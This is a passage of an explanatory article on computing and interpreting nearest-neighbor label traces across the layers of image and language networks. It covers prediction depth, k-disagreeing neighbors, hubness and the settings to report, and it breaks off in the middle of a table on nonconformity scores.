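# Nearest-neighbor labels across the layers of a neural network: computing them, reading them, and what they show about a decision

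## What the labels of nearest neighbors can show about a network's layers

Nearest-neighbor labels help show how a neural network sorts inputs into classes. The network processes an input in a series of steps, called layers. After each layer, one can find the training examples closest to the input at that point and look up their labels. Researchers have used the sequence of labels from the first layer to the last to estimate how hard an input is to classify, to catch mistakes, and to identify where in the network the answer formed.

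### Layers and representations

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs with ten labels, including airplane, bird, cat, frog, ship and truck. A network learns from the 50,000 training images, and researchers hold back the 10,000 test images to measure how well it labels images it hasn't seen.

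What enters the network is a list of 3,072 numbers: 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each. The first layer turns this list into another list by simple arithmetic (multiply by stored weights, add up, apply a nonlinear function). The second layer does the same to the result, and so on. With L layers the whole network is a chain,

f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … ),

where x is the input and each f on the right is one layer. The final list has one number per class, and the class with the largest number is the network's prediction. During training, an algorithm compares the predictions for the training images with their labels and adjusts the weights, many thousands of times, to shrink the errors. After that the weights stay fixed.

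An input's representation at a given layer is the list of numbers that the network produces for it at that layer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) gives the usual picture, in which early layers represent shapes and colors, later layers combine them into parts of objects, and the last layer's representation is the prediction itself.

At any given layer, the representations of two images are lists of the same length, so we can measure the distance between them. The familiar choice is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (4, 6) are 5 apart. Another common choice, cosine similarity, compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their overall size. With either measure, two images can be far apart at one layer and close together at the next, because each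 layer changes their representations.

### The neighbors and their vote

Finding an input's neighbors requires a reference set of labeled examples, which is nearly always the training set. The researcher runs every reference example through the network and stores its representations. For a new input, the researcher picks a layer and finds the k reference examples whose representations at that layer are closest to the input's. The researcher also chooses k, and published studies have used values from 1 to 75. Predicting the most common label among the k neighbors gives a second, much simpler classifier built on that one layer, called a k-nearest-neighbors (k-NN) probe.

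The neighbor-label trace lists the label counts at every layer, in order. The made-up example below uses a photograph of a cat and k = 10.

| Point in the network | Labels of the ten nearest training images | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Input (raw pixels) | 3 dog, 2 cat, 2 frog, 2 bird, 1 deer | dog |
| Layer 4 | 4 dog, 3 cat, 2 deer, 1 frog | dog |
| Layer 8 | 6 cat, 3 dog, 1 deer | cat |
| Layer 12 | 9 cat, 1 dog | cat |
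| Output | 10 cat | cat |

At the input, images are close when their pixels match, so the nearest neighbors of a brown cat on a green lawn are brown things on green backgrounds, whatever their class. Some layers later, most of the frogs and birds are gone and the neighbors are mainly four-legged animals. By layer 8 most of the neighbors are cats, and at the output all of them are. The program runs a new search at each layer, so the ten images in one row generally differ from the ten in the next.

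In real networks, too, the labels of nearest neighbors match the network's prediction more often in later layers, on average. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, checked whether the label of the single nearest training image matched the network's prediction. It matched for 32.8 percent of the images after the first layer, 75.6 percent after three large blocks of layers, and 88.1 percent at the last layer. (With ten equally common classes, a neighbor picked at random would match about 10 percent of the time.) On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the labels already matched for 96.2 percent of the images at the first layer they checked. Mixed labels in early layers are therefore typical of harder images like those in CIFAR-10, rather than of images whose pixels alone are nearly enough to identify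 the class.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of explaining a network's output with similar training examples goes back at least to 1999, when Caruana and colleagues compared representations in a network with a single layer. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel extended the search for similar examples to every layer of a deep network. They wanted to flag predictions that the training data do not support, including predictions on adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered on purpose to make the network misclassify them.

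They proposed that a change in the neighbors' labels between lower and higher layers indicates a misprediction. They reasoned that an image starts out in its correct class because it is an image of that class. If the network predicts another class, some layer must have moved the image's representation away from the correct class and toward the wrong one, and the neighbors' labels should change accordingly.

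The starting point of that argument is weaker than it looks. A cat picture belongs to the class "cat" by definition, but its nearest neighbors in raw pixels may be dogs and frogs, as in the table. In Yadav and Chaudhuri's CIFAR-10 network, about two thirds of the test images began with a neighbor whose label differed from the eventual prediction. No competent CIFAR-10 classifier gets that many images wrong, so a change of labels must be common among correct predictions too. Papernot and McDaniel's procedure was more careful than the intuition behind it. They counted the disagreeing neighbors over all layers and compared the count with those of held-out images whose labels they knew, so an ordinary amount of early disagreement does not make an image suspect.

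To study memorization, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, compared a network's output with k-NN votes at various layers, using k = 30. A k-NN classifier learns only by storing its training examples, so if a network's answers on new images closely match those of a k-NN classifier, the network may be relying on stored examples too. Cohen et al. took the agreement they found as initial evidence that a network that generalizes well classifies new images by their nearest training neighbors.

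Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced prediction depth in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. It is the earliest layer at which the k-NN probe, and every probe after it, gives the network's final prediction. For the cat in the table, it is layer 8 if we check only the five points shown. They regard inputs with a low prediction depth as easy for the network and those with a high one as hard. The images they display fit this view, since those with the lowest depths look typical of their class, while those with the highest look confusing or have a wrong label.

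The layer-by-layer experiments in the 2018 and 2021 papers on deep k-NN and prediction depth used small image classifiers. Papernot and McDaniel also looked up neighbors in a full-size ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, but only at the last layer before the output and for two crops of one photograph. Baldock and colleagues trained three kinds of network on four collections of small images. They expected their results to hold for larger models and for tasks other than images, but left testing this to others. Prediction depth is still used with small images. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) built an interactive viewer around it and tried the viewer on VGG16, a mid-2010s network design, trained on CIFAR-10.

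### True label, prediction, neighbors' labels

Three different labels are in play whenever someone reads a trace, and much confusion comes from running them together. The true label is the correct class of the input. The prediction is the class that the network outputs. The neighbors' labels are the labels that the reference examples carry in the dataset, which people assigned before the network existed. (They are not the network's predictions for those examples, though for training images the two usually coincide.)

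For the cat above, all three agree in the end, but Meng and colleagues show real images for which they do not. One is an airplane seen directly from the side, so its wings hardly show. The network classifies it as a ship. At the input and in the earlier layers, its neighbors include airplanes, most of them photographed at an oblique angle, but in later layers the neighbors shift to ships. Another image is a truck without a cab, which the network also classifies as a ship. Its prediction depth is very low because ship is the most common label among its neighbors from almost the first layer onward. Someone looking only for a change of labels would see little sign of the error.

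In another case from the same study, the network misclassifies a group of cat images, but the k-NN vote at the inner layers is consistently "cat" for many of them. Meng and colleagues suggest that these images may lie close to the boundary between two classes, or that the network never learned to fit them properly. They offer their readings of individual images as first guesses that still need testing.

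"The neighbors agree" is incomplete without saying whether agreement means the share of neighbors whose label matches the input's true label or the share whose label matches the network's prediction. The two shares are equal when the network classifies the input correctly but can differ widely when it doesn't. Baldock and colleagues considered defining prediction depth by the true label but chose the prediction instead. Under the true-label definition, a misclassified input might have no layer from which the probes agree on that label, so misclassified inputs would have needed a separate rule.

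The "true" label is also just the label recorded in the dataset, and it can be wrong. Papernot and McDaniel searched two collections of digit images for test images whose neighbors strongly supported a class other than the recorded one. They found, among others, a handwritten 4 labeled as a 9 and a 5 from a house number labeled as a 1. In cases like these, the neighbors disagree with the recorded label because the dataset is mislabeled.

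### Three questions one might put to a trace

The simplest use of a trace is to find the layer at which information about the class is in a form that a neighbor vote can pick up. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) measures this at each layer as the share of a point's k nearest neighbors that belong to the point's own class, averaged over all the data. It sets k to a tenth of the number of images per class and reports that the findings hold over a wide range of k.

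The depth at which a class becomes readable depends on the probe as well as the layer. Baldock and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which separates classes with flat boundaries instead of a vote among neighbors. In a VGG16 network, it could split the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly by class after the first convolution (the basic operation of an image network), where the k-NN probe was still making many errors. The best layer also depends on whether the probe is scored against the network's predictions or the true labels. Yadav and Chaudhuri found the last layer best because neighbors there matched the network's predictions most often. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) scores a different kind of probe against the true labels of CIFAR-10 images, for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and the best results typically came from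 one or two stages before the end. These findings are compatible because the layer that best matches a network's predictions, including its mistakes, need not be the layer from which the true labels are easiest to recover.

Prediction depth measures the layer at which the neighbors' vote for a single input settles on the network's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. This can be many layers away from where the correct class becomes readable. For the misclassified cats, the correct class was readable at the inner layers, but the vote had not yet reached the network's final label. For the truck without a cab, by contrast, the vote settled early on an incorrect class.

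People usually want to know at which layer the network makes its decision, and it is easy to confuse that layer with the one where the answer stops changing. Baldock and colleagues qualified their claim, writing that the prediction is "effectively" determined by the layer that prediction depth identifies. Later usage has sometimes dropped that qualification. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) describes prediction depth as the layer "at which the model commits to its answer", and computes it from the model's own top prediction at each layer, without using neighbors. The term "prediction depth" therefore now covers two measurements, and neither shows that the model commits to its answer at that layer.

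Even an accurate trace cannot establish by itself how a network reached a decision. The network does not consult its training images when it classifies a new one. An observer runs the neighbor search separately, and the network would give the same output without it. Probes in general have the advantage that they allow the study of a network "without changing" its behavior (*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). But a method that changes nothing cannot show what would have happened if a layer had produced something else.

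*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a thesis written in 2022, examines several networks, including Image GPT, which learned to generate pictures without ever seeing a class label. In its middle layers, the nearest neighbors of an image still tend to belong to the same class. The class can therefore be read from those layers, although the network makes no decision about classes.

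A typical trained classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so in one sense the input fixes the prediction before any layer runs. Saying that the network decides at layer 8 must therefore mean something stronger, for instance that altering the representation at layer 8 changes the answer in a predictable way, or that the later layers could be quite different without affecting the answer. Testing such a claim requires intervening on the network and observing the output. Yadav and Chaudhuri intervened on the training data instead, removing an input's neighbors and retraining. This tests whether those examples influenced what the network learned, but not which layer decides. Evidence about the influence of training examples is also still early, and *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) concludes that how training cases shape a network's choices "remains unclear".

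## How to compute the trace

To compute a neighbor-label trace, one freezes the trained network, stores the reference representations at the chosen layers, runs the input, searches each layer for the k nearest references, and records their labels. This requires settling about a dozen details, several of which can change the resulting labels.

Papernot and McDaniel used these steps in 2018, and later studies mostly differ in the settings.

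### Freezing the network and storing the references

Freezing a network means fixing its weights and removing any randomness from its computation. If the network uses dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, dropout has to be off. Batch normalization normally rescales activations using averages over the images being processed together, so it has to use fixed averages instead. Otherwise, an image's representation could vary between runs or depend on the other images in its batch. The convolutional networks of Baldock and colleagues avoid the batch problem because their VGG16 has no batch normalization and their ResNet18 (an 18-layer network) normalizes each image separately.

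Random crops and flips, which many people use to vary the training images, should be off too. You can easily test all of this by feeding a stored reference image back in as the input. The image should match itself at distance zero at every layer, apart from rounding error.

You can also compute traces for a network that is still learning. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) computed prediction depths at several stages of training to catch shortcuts early. Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data but not in the cases that matter. The network's weights differ at each stage, so each stage needs its own stored representations.

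### Which layers to probe

A stage of an image network usually contains a convolution, perhaps a normalization, and a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A researcher can store the representation after any of these operations. Baldock and colleagues tried k-NN probes after every operation in a VGG16 and in two fully connected networks. The probes were least accurate right after a ReLU and most accurate right before one, so the researchers chose to place them before the ReLU.

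The ReLU probably lowers accuracy because it erases differences between negative activations. For example, −5 and −0.1 both become zero. A probe placed before the ReLU can therefore pick up information that later layers never receive. Baldock and colleagues deal with this by counting the ReLU as the start of the next layer, which is reasonable. Someone who wants to know what information reaches the later layers may still prefer to probe after the ReLU, although accuracy is somewhat lower there.

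Mixing the two placements is worse than using either one throughout, because it makes average probe accuracy rise and fall from layer to layer. Prediction depth requires every later probe to agree, so one weak probe near the end can raise the depth of many inputs.

Each block in ResNet18 has a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. Baldock and colleagues placed their probes after that addition. A representation taken in the middle of a block is incomplete because part of the information is traveling along the skip connection. A ResNet18 trace has only eleven points: the raw input, the first normalization, the eight blocks and the softmax (the function that turns the final scores into probabilities).

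The last point is also a check on the whole pipeline. After the softmax, the k-NN probe of Baldock and colleagues disagreed with the network on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs, and in most of their models it never disagreed. If a probe disagrees much more often than this, the first thing to suspect is a bug, such as labels stored in the wrong order.

### Turning a layer's output into one list

For each image, a convolution produces a stack of maps, in which each number corresponds to a place in the picture. The first convolution of VGG16 turns a CIFAR-10 image into 64 maps of 32 × 32 numbers, or 65,536 in all. The simplest option is to join them into one list. This keeps all the information but makes the comparison depend on position, so a cat on the left of the picture and the same cat on the right may be far apart. Averaging each map leaves 64 numbers and no information about position. For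 large images, such as 512 × 512 pixels, Murali and colleagues compromised by shrinking the maps to 8 × 8 before the search.

Averaging feature maps over all positions can hide features that depend on location. In a toy dataset of theirs, even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner, odd digits have one in the bottom right, and a fully connected network learns to use the patch's position. If a convolutional network did the same, averaging its early maps would give nearly the same numbers for both kinds of patch, and the trace would miss the feature that separates the classes. Flattened maps keep the position, but the early neighbors may then share a layout or a background and little else. It is worth computing both versions for a few hundred inputs. If the vote settles at different layers, the result depends on the pooling, and the write-up should say so.

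Transformers raise a similar problem because they produce one list of numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so a longer text yields more lists. To compare texts, one has to choose a position or average over all of them. In a language model that predicts the next token, each position receives information only from itself and the tokens before it, so only the last position covers the whole text. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, used the last token to compare texts this way. Their texts were 20-word excerpts that stopped at random points, so the last token could be almost any token.

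The last position serves to predict the next word, so its nearest neighbors may be texts that break off in a similar place. This is a drawback if the labels concern the topic of the text. If the neighbors share an ending but not a topic, one can end every text with the same few words or average the activations over positions. For a transformer trained as a classifier, the natural choice is the position that feeds its output layer.

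### Distance

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different nearest neighbors. Suppose an input is at (1, 1) and the two candidates are at (10, 10) and (1, 0). The first candidate points in the same direction as the input but is 12.7 away. The second is 1 away but points 45 degrees off. The first is therefore the nearest neighbor by cosine similarity, and the second is the nearest by Euclidean distance.

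If we first scale every list to length 1, the disagreement disappears, because for two such lists u and v

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so the smallest distance always goes with the largest cosine. The real choice, then, is whether the overall size of the activations should count. The next layer does use it, which speaks for Euclidean distance. On the other hand, size may reflect the contrast of a photograph more than its content, which speaks for cosine. Papernot and McDaniel used cosine similarity. Murali and colleagues used the sum of absolute differences in a smoothed version of their k-NN probe. When a distance suits the data badly, the neighbors tend to share something irrelevant, for example that they are all washed-out pictures with small activations.

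### Distance concentration and hubs

In high dimensions, distances can become so similar that "nearest" means very little. This is called distance concentration, and a little noise can then change which points are nearest. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate it with random points from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. In 300 dimensions, most of the 10,000 distances they drew were around 25 and none was below 20. In theory, the average is 24.5 and the standard deviation is about 1. In 3 dimensions, the standard deviation is also about 1 but the average is only 2.3, so distances vary much more relative to their average.

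A related problem is that some points, called hubs, turn up among the nearest neighbors of very many others. The k-occurrence of a point x is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbors. Its average is always exactly k, since every point has k neighbors to hand out. In low dimensions most points are near that average. In high dimensions a few points can have enormous counts while many have zero. The usual measure is the skewness of the counts,

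S = average of ((N − μ) / σ)³,

where N is a point's k-occurrence, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all points. Symmetric counts give 0 and a long tail of hubs gives a large positive number.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain how hubs arise in Gaussian data. The squared distance between two points is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y.

Two random high-dimensional vectors are almost at right angles, so the last term is small compared with the other two. The last term also varies with x, whereas ‖y‖² is the same for every x. A point y closer to the center is therefore more likely to be the nearest neighbor of any other point. Deleting it doesn't help, because the next most central point takes its place.

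Hubs can distort a trace. *scikit-hubness* (2019) points out that they can spread their class labels too widely, while other points are never retrieved at all. If the hubs at an early layer are mostly ships, the vote there will lean toward ships for inputs of every class. The truck without a cab that Meng and colleagues describe may well have received its early ship votes because it looks like a ship, but it would be worth checking whether the same ship images are also neighbors of frogs.

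Several groups have measured these effects in real representations. Nielsen and colleagues compared the last-layer representations of 50,000 excerpts from each of three text collections in five language models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of these models, Pythia, every distance between excerpts from the book collection was above 15, and only two were below 20. The distances were less tightly bunched than in the Gaussian example, but the k-occurrences were highly skewed, and the hubs were neighbors of excerpts with unrelated meanings. Salvy and colleagues found hubs in the image representations that researchers use to judge generated pictures. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) reports a skewness above 1.0 for several text-embedding models.

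These measurements come from finished representations, not from the successive layers of a small image classifier. A classifier's late layers separate the classes, so neighbor votes there should be more robust than the Gaussian example suggests. The early layers are the ones to check first. With 10,000 test images, 50,000 references and k = 30, each reference image appears in 6 neighbor lists on average. Nielsen and colleagues counted a point as a hub if it appeared ten times as often as expected, which here would mean 60 lists.

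Salvy and colleagues report that scaling vectors to length 1, as cosine similarity does, does not remove the hubs from real image representations. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), scaling Gaussian data this way cut the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37, but Gaussian data are a special case because after scaling they lie evenly on a sphere and no point is more central than another. Reducing the number of dimensions does not remove hubs either, unless it discards information, because hubs depend on how many dimensions the data actually vary in.

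Local scaling works better. For each reference example x, compute μ(x), its average distance to its own nearest neighbors, and rank the references by

d(input, x) / √μ(x).

Hubs sit in crowded regions, where μ is small, so the division increases their distances relative to those of other points. A hub at distance 10 with μ = 4 gets a score of 5, while an ordinary point at distance 11 with μ = 9 gets 3.7, so the ordinary point now ranks as nearer. Salvy and colleagues tested several corrections on 17 combinations of dataset and representation. A version that repeats this scaling until all the averages are equal did best in every case.

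Correcting by default would be a mistake, though. A typical cat photograph near the center of the cat images may be a hub for other cats, but its label is right for them. Nielsen and colleagues found a different kind of harmless hub in the next-word predictions of language models. Those hubs were common words and often the right guess. The corrected trace also describes an adjusted geometry instead of the layer's own. If the skewness is high, it makes sense to compute the trace with and without the correction and see whether the vote changes.

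### Search

An exact search compares the input with every reference example, so it always finds the nearest neighbors. It is usually practical for the small datasets in this literature. An approximate search is faster but may miss some of them.

Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns representations to buckets with functions that tend to put similar ones together, and compared the input only with references that shared a bucket with it. Meng and colleagues needed fast results for their interactive viewer, so they first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then ran an approximate search. PCA can drop a direction in which the data vary little but which separates two classes. It also normally subtracts the average representation first, which changes cosines but not Euclidean distances.

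You can measure the accuracy of an approximate search by running an exact search for a few hundred inputs and counting how many of the true neighbors the approximate search finds at each layer. The misses may not be random, since *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) argues that searches in one common type of index, a graph that links nearby points, visit hubs far more often than other points. Meng and colleagues also display a histogram of the distances from an input to its neighbors, to help users judge how far to trust the vote. Thirty neighbors at almost the same distance from the input are weak evidence, even if they share a label.

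### Choosing k

Papernot and McDaniel tried a range of values for k and chose 75. Baldock and colleagues used 30, and Murali and colleagues used 29. When Baldock and colleagues compared k = 3, 10 and 30 for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the probe accuracies differed about as much as they did between networks trained from different random starting points. Murali and colleagues found that their results barely changed for k between 5 and 30.

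These tests are reassuring about averages over many images, but they do not show whether a single image's trace is stable. If raising k from 10 to 30 made 300 correct votes wrong and 300 wrong votes correct at some layer, the average accuracy there would not change, but 600 images would have a different label.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the noise. Treat the k neighbors as independent draws from a large pool of similar images, a share s of which carry the label in question. The observed share then has a standard error of

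√(s(1 − s) / k).

For s = 0.5, the standard error is 0.158 at k = 10, 0.091 at k = 30, and 0.058 at k = 75. So if 15 of 30 neighbors are cats at one layer and 18 of 30 at the next, the difference is about one standard error and doesn't need an explanation. Real neighbors aren't independent, since several may be near-copies of one another, so the true uncertainty is larger.

For two classes, Murali and colleagues treated a layer's vote as invalid if a class's share was within 0.1 of one half. At k = 29, that means 12 to 17 votes. The 0.1 margin is close to one standard error. They left the prediction depth undefined if any of the last three layers gave an invalid vote.

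A larger k reduces the noise but includes more distant neighbors. Suppose the training set contains 20 airplanes seen directly from the side, and they are the 20 nearest neighbors of a new airplane seen from the same angle. They make up two thirds of the vote at k = 30 but only 27 percent at k = 75, where ships could outvote them. A single search for the 75 nearest neighbors, sorted by distance, also gives the nearest 10 and 30, so k doesn't have to be chosen in advance. If the winning label changes between these values of k, the vote is too close to call.

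### The reference set

If the input is a training example, it has to be left out of its own neighbors. Otherwise it is at distance zero at every layer and always votes for its own label. At k = 1, that makes every probe perfect on the training set. At k = 30 it is only one vote, but it distorts the results most for mislabeled training images, which people most want to examine, because it always supports the wrong label. Searching for k + 1 neighbors and removing the input by its index avoids this. Removing everything at distance zero would also remove exact duplicates.

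Near-duplicates have a similar effect and are harder to deal with. Meng and colleagues give examples of test images that people find hard to classify but whose neighbors in the early layers include very similar training images, so the vote is correct from those layers on. Whether to remove such pairs depends on the research question, but the researcher should at least look for them.

Wrong labels in the reference set do less harm to the vote when they are scattered across classes than when they are systematic. Suppose that 40 percent of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes, and that an input's 30 nearest neighbors all show cats. About 18 will be labeled "cat", and each other class will get one or two votes. The vote still comes out right, but the share of neighbors labeled "cat" drops from 100 percent to about 60. If all the wrong labels were "dog", the expected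 count would be 18 to 12, and "dog" would sometimes win by chance.

Class imbalance can distort a trace from the first layer. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, is one of the rarer labels in the chest X-rays that Murali and colleagues studied, with a prevalence they put at at least 1 in 30. If the prevalence is 1 in 30 and a layer carries no information about the disease, about one of 29 neighbors will have the label, so the vote will be "no pneumothorax" for practically every image. An X-ray without pneumothorax then seems to settle on the right answer at the raw pixels, only because that label is the common one.

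One remedy is to weight each neighbor to offset the size of its class. With this prevalence, each pneumothorax image would count 29 times as much as a healthy one, so one pneumothorax image among 29 neighbors would outweigh the other 28. By chance alone, 63 percent of inputs would have at least one pneumothorax image among their neighbors. A reference set with equal numbers from each class gives more stable results, but it discards most of the healthy images, and the remaining neighbors lie farther away. With either method, it helps to show each label's share of the neighbors next to its share of the reference set.

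A class with fewer than k members also can't receive all k votes. If it has 12 members and k is 30, its share can never exceed 40 percent, even at a layer that separates the classes perfectly, and any class with 13 votes beats it. It is sensible to set k well below the size of the smallest class and use the same k for all classes, so that the shares remain comparable.

### Time and memory

Take VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images as references, and store the raw pixels, the output of each of the 13 convolutions and the ten final probabilities. At four bytes per number, the memory depends heavily on how much of each layer one keeps:

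| What to keep | Numbers per image | Memory for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 279,562 | 56 GB |
| Maps shrunk to at most 8 × 8 | 107,530 | 22 GB |
| One average per map | 7,306 | 1.5 GB |
| 100 PCA directions per point, plus the final probabilities | 1,410 | 0.3 GB |

There is no need to hold all of this at once. Working through the layers one at a time, the largest takes 13 GB.

An exact search over the full representations takes about 2 × 50,000 × 279,562 operations per input, or 28 billion. That is roughly 45 times the approximately 0.63 billion operations VGG16 uses to classify the same image. For all 10,000 test images, the search takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is half a minute at 10 trillion operations per second (within reach of a graphics card) or about 47 minutes at 100 billion. Reading the data and sorting the distances take additional time. Using one average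 per map reduces the search to about as many operations as the classification.

### Settings to report

Another researcher would need the following to reproduce a trace. The entries in the right-hand column are examples for the VGG16 case.

| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Network and stage of training | VGG16, end of training, dropout off |
| Preprocessing | Same for references and inputs, no random crops or flips |
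| Probe points | Raw pixels, 13 convolutions before the ReLU, softmax |
| Reduction of each layer's output | Maps flattened, no PCA |
| Distance | Euclidean, no rescaling |
| Search | Exact (if approximate: method and share of true neighbors found) |
| k | 30, repeated at 10 and 75 |
| Ties | The tied class with the closest neighbor wins |
| Reference set | All 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, labels as recorded |
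| Input's own entry | Removed by index number |
| Class weights | None |
| Hubs | Skewness and highest k-occurrence at each layer, no correction |
| Repetition | Five networks trained from different random starting points |

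## How to reduce a trace to numbers

With 30 neighbors at each of the 15 probe points of a VGG16, one image yields 450 labels, and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images yield 4.5 million. To compare inputs, researchers reduce each trace to a few numbers, which always loses some information.

The trace below is a made-up example that lets readers work out each measure by hand. The input is a photograph of a cat, the network wrongly predicts "dog", and the only classes are cat, dog and fox. Layer 0 is the input, layer 5 is the output, and k = 10.

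| Layer | Cat, dog, fox | Vote | Agreement with the prediction | Agreement with the true label | k-Disagreeing Neighbors | Distinct labels | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 3, 3 | cat | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 5, 4, 1 | cat | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 1 | dog | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 1 | cat | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 2, 8, 0 | dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.72 |
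| 5 | 0, 10, 0 | dog | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

### Measures for a single layer

Let n_λ(c) be the number of neighbors at layer λ with label c. Agreement with the prediction, dog, is n_λ(dog) / k. Agreement with the true label, cat, is n_λ(cat) / k, and the average of this share over a dataset is called neighborhood overlap. The remaining neighbors are foxes, so if there are any, you can't calculate one share from the other alone.

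The number of distinct labels is the crudest measure of how mixed the neighbors are. It is 3 at both layer 0 and layer 1, although the foxes drop from three to one. Label entropy takes the proportions into account:

H_λ = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, with p_c = n_λ(c) / k,

where the sum runs over the labels present. At layer 1 this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of labels, which is 2.97 at layer 0, 2.57 at layer 1 and 1.65 at layer 4.

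Entropy does not depend on which label is ahead. Layers 1, 2 and 3 have the same entropy, although the vote goes from cat to dog and back. At layer 5 the entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong. Entropy also tends to be too low when k is small, because ten neighbors can easily include none with a rare label. Values for k = 10 and k = 30 are therefore not comparable.

Baldock and colleagues use the same formula, but their p_c is the share of networks in an ensemble that predict class c for an input. A high value therefore means that separately trained networks disagree about the input, not that one network places it among neighbors with mixed labels.

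### k-Disagreeing Neighbors

k-Disagreeing Neighbors, or kDN, is the share of an input's neighbors that do not have its true label. It equals 1 minus the agreement with the true label. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier defined it in 2014, in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, as one of several measures meant to explain why some examples are hard to classify. They ran nine learning algorithms on more than 190,000 examples from 64 datasets. For 17.5 percent of the examples, at least half of the algorithms gave the wrong class, and for 2.3 percent all nine did. They identified overlap between classes as a principal cause, and kDN measures that overlap in the immediate surroundings of one example.

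Smith and colleagues searched for neighbors among the original features, without a network. In the constructed trace, their measure is the layer 0 value, 0.6. It describes the data, so training a different network would not change it.

Meng and colleagues extended kDN to every layer, which made it unclear whether the score measures the neighbors' disagreement with the true label or with the model's prediction. They take high scores across the layers as a sign that the neighbors' classes differ from the model's predictions, and they found such scores for the misclassified cats whose inner-layer votes were often "cat". This fits a score computed against the prediction better than one computed against the true label. The two scores differ greatly for the constructed trace: disagreement with the true label is 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, and disagreement with the prediction is 0.7, 0.6, 0.5,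 0.6, 0.2, 0.0. Anyone reporting kDN for inner layers should therefore say which label they used.

Researchers still use and revise the original measure. In *Dynamic disagreeing neighbors*, Aceña, Lancho and colleagues (2025) compared it with a new variant on 65 two-class datasets and report that the variant has a more stable relationship with classifier performance. They were measuring the difficulty of datasets, so their comparison doesn't show which version would work better inside a network.

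### First match and prediction depth

Let v_λ be the winning label at layer λ and ŷ the network's prediction. Two ways of locating the prediction in the trace are

first match = min { λ : v_λ = ŷ },

prediction depth = min { ℓ : v_λ = ŷ for every λ ≥ ℓ }.

The votes in the constructed trace are cat, cat, dog, cat, dog, dog. The first match is at layer 2, but the vote goes back to cat at layer 3, so the prediction depth is 4.

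The first match can easily be an accident. With ten classes, a vote at a layer that carries no information about the class matches the prediction about one time in ten. Over four such layers, if the votes were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. Prediction depth ignores these early matches, but a stray vote at a late layer can make it too high. If ten probes remain after the vote has settled and each has a 1 percent chance of a stray vote, about 10 percent of inputs will get too high a depth. Adding probe points creates more chances for this late error.

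The published definitions of prediction depth differ slightly. Baldock and colleagues compare each vote with the network's output, and they assign no depth if the k-NN probe after the softmax disagrees with that output. Murali and colleagues use a formula that compares each vote with the later votes. The two definitions agree whenever the last probe matches the network's output. When it doesn't match, which can happen in a partly trained network, the formula gives the depth of an answer that the network did not output.

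Depth also depends on how many layers are counted. A depth of 4 is late in the constructed trace but early in a VGG16. To compare architectures, Baldock and colleagues rescaled depth to run from 0 to 1, so the depth of 4 in the constructed trace becomes 4/5 = 0.8. They also kept depths for training images, whose labels the network has had a chance to fit, separate from depths for held-out images.

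*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* applies the measure to five language models answering multiple-choice questions. It replaces the k-NN probe with the tuned lens, a trained map at each layer that turns the activations into probabilities for the next token. The researchers keep only the scores of the answer letters and rescale them into probabilities, so every layer has a leading letter, even when all the letters were improbable before rescaling. With four options, an uninformative layer would match the final answer about a quarter of the time. The depth found this way depends on how the lens was trained, while a k-NN depth depends on the reference set and the distance metric, so a depth of 20 from one method doesn't mean the same as a depth of 20 from the other.

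### Nonconformity

Nonconformity measures how poorly the neighbors support a candidate label. Papernot and McDaniel count the neighbors that lack the label and add up the counts over the layers after the input:

α(c) = Σ (k − n_λ(c)), for λ = 1 to L.

For the constructed trace, L is 5 and there are 50 neighbors to count:

| Candidate label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Nonconformity |
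|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
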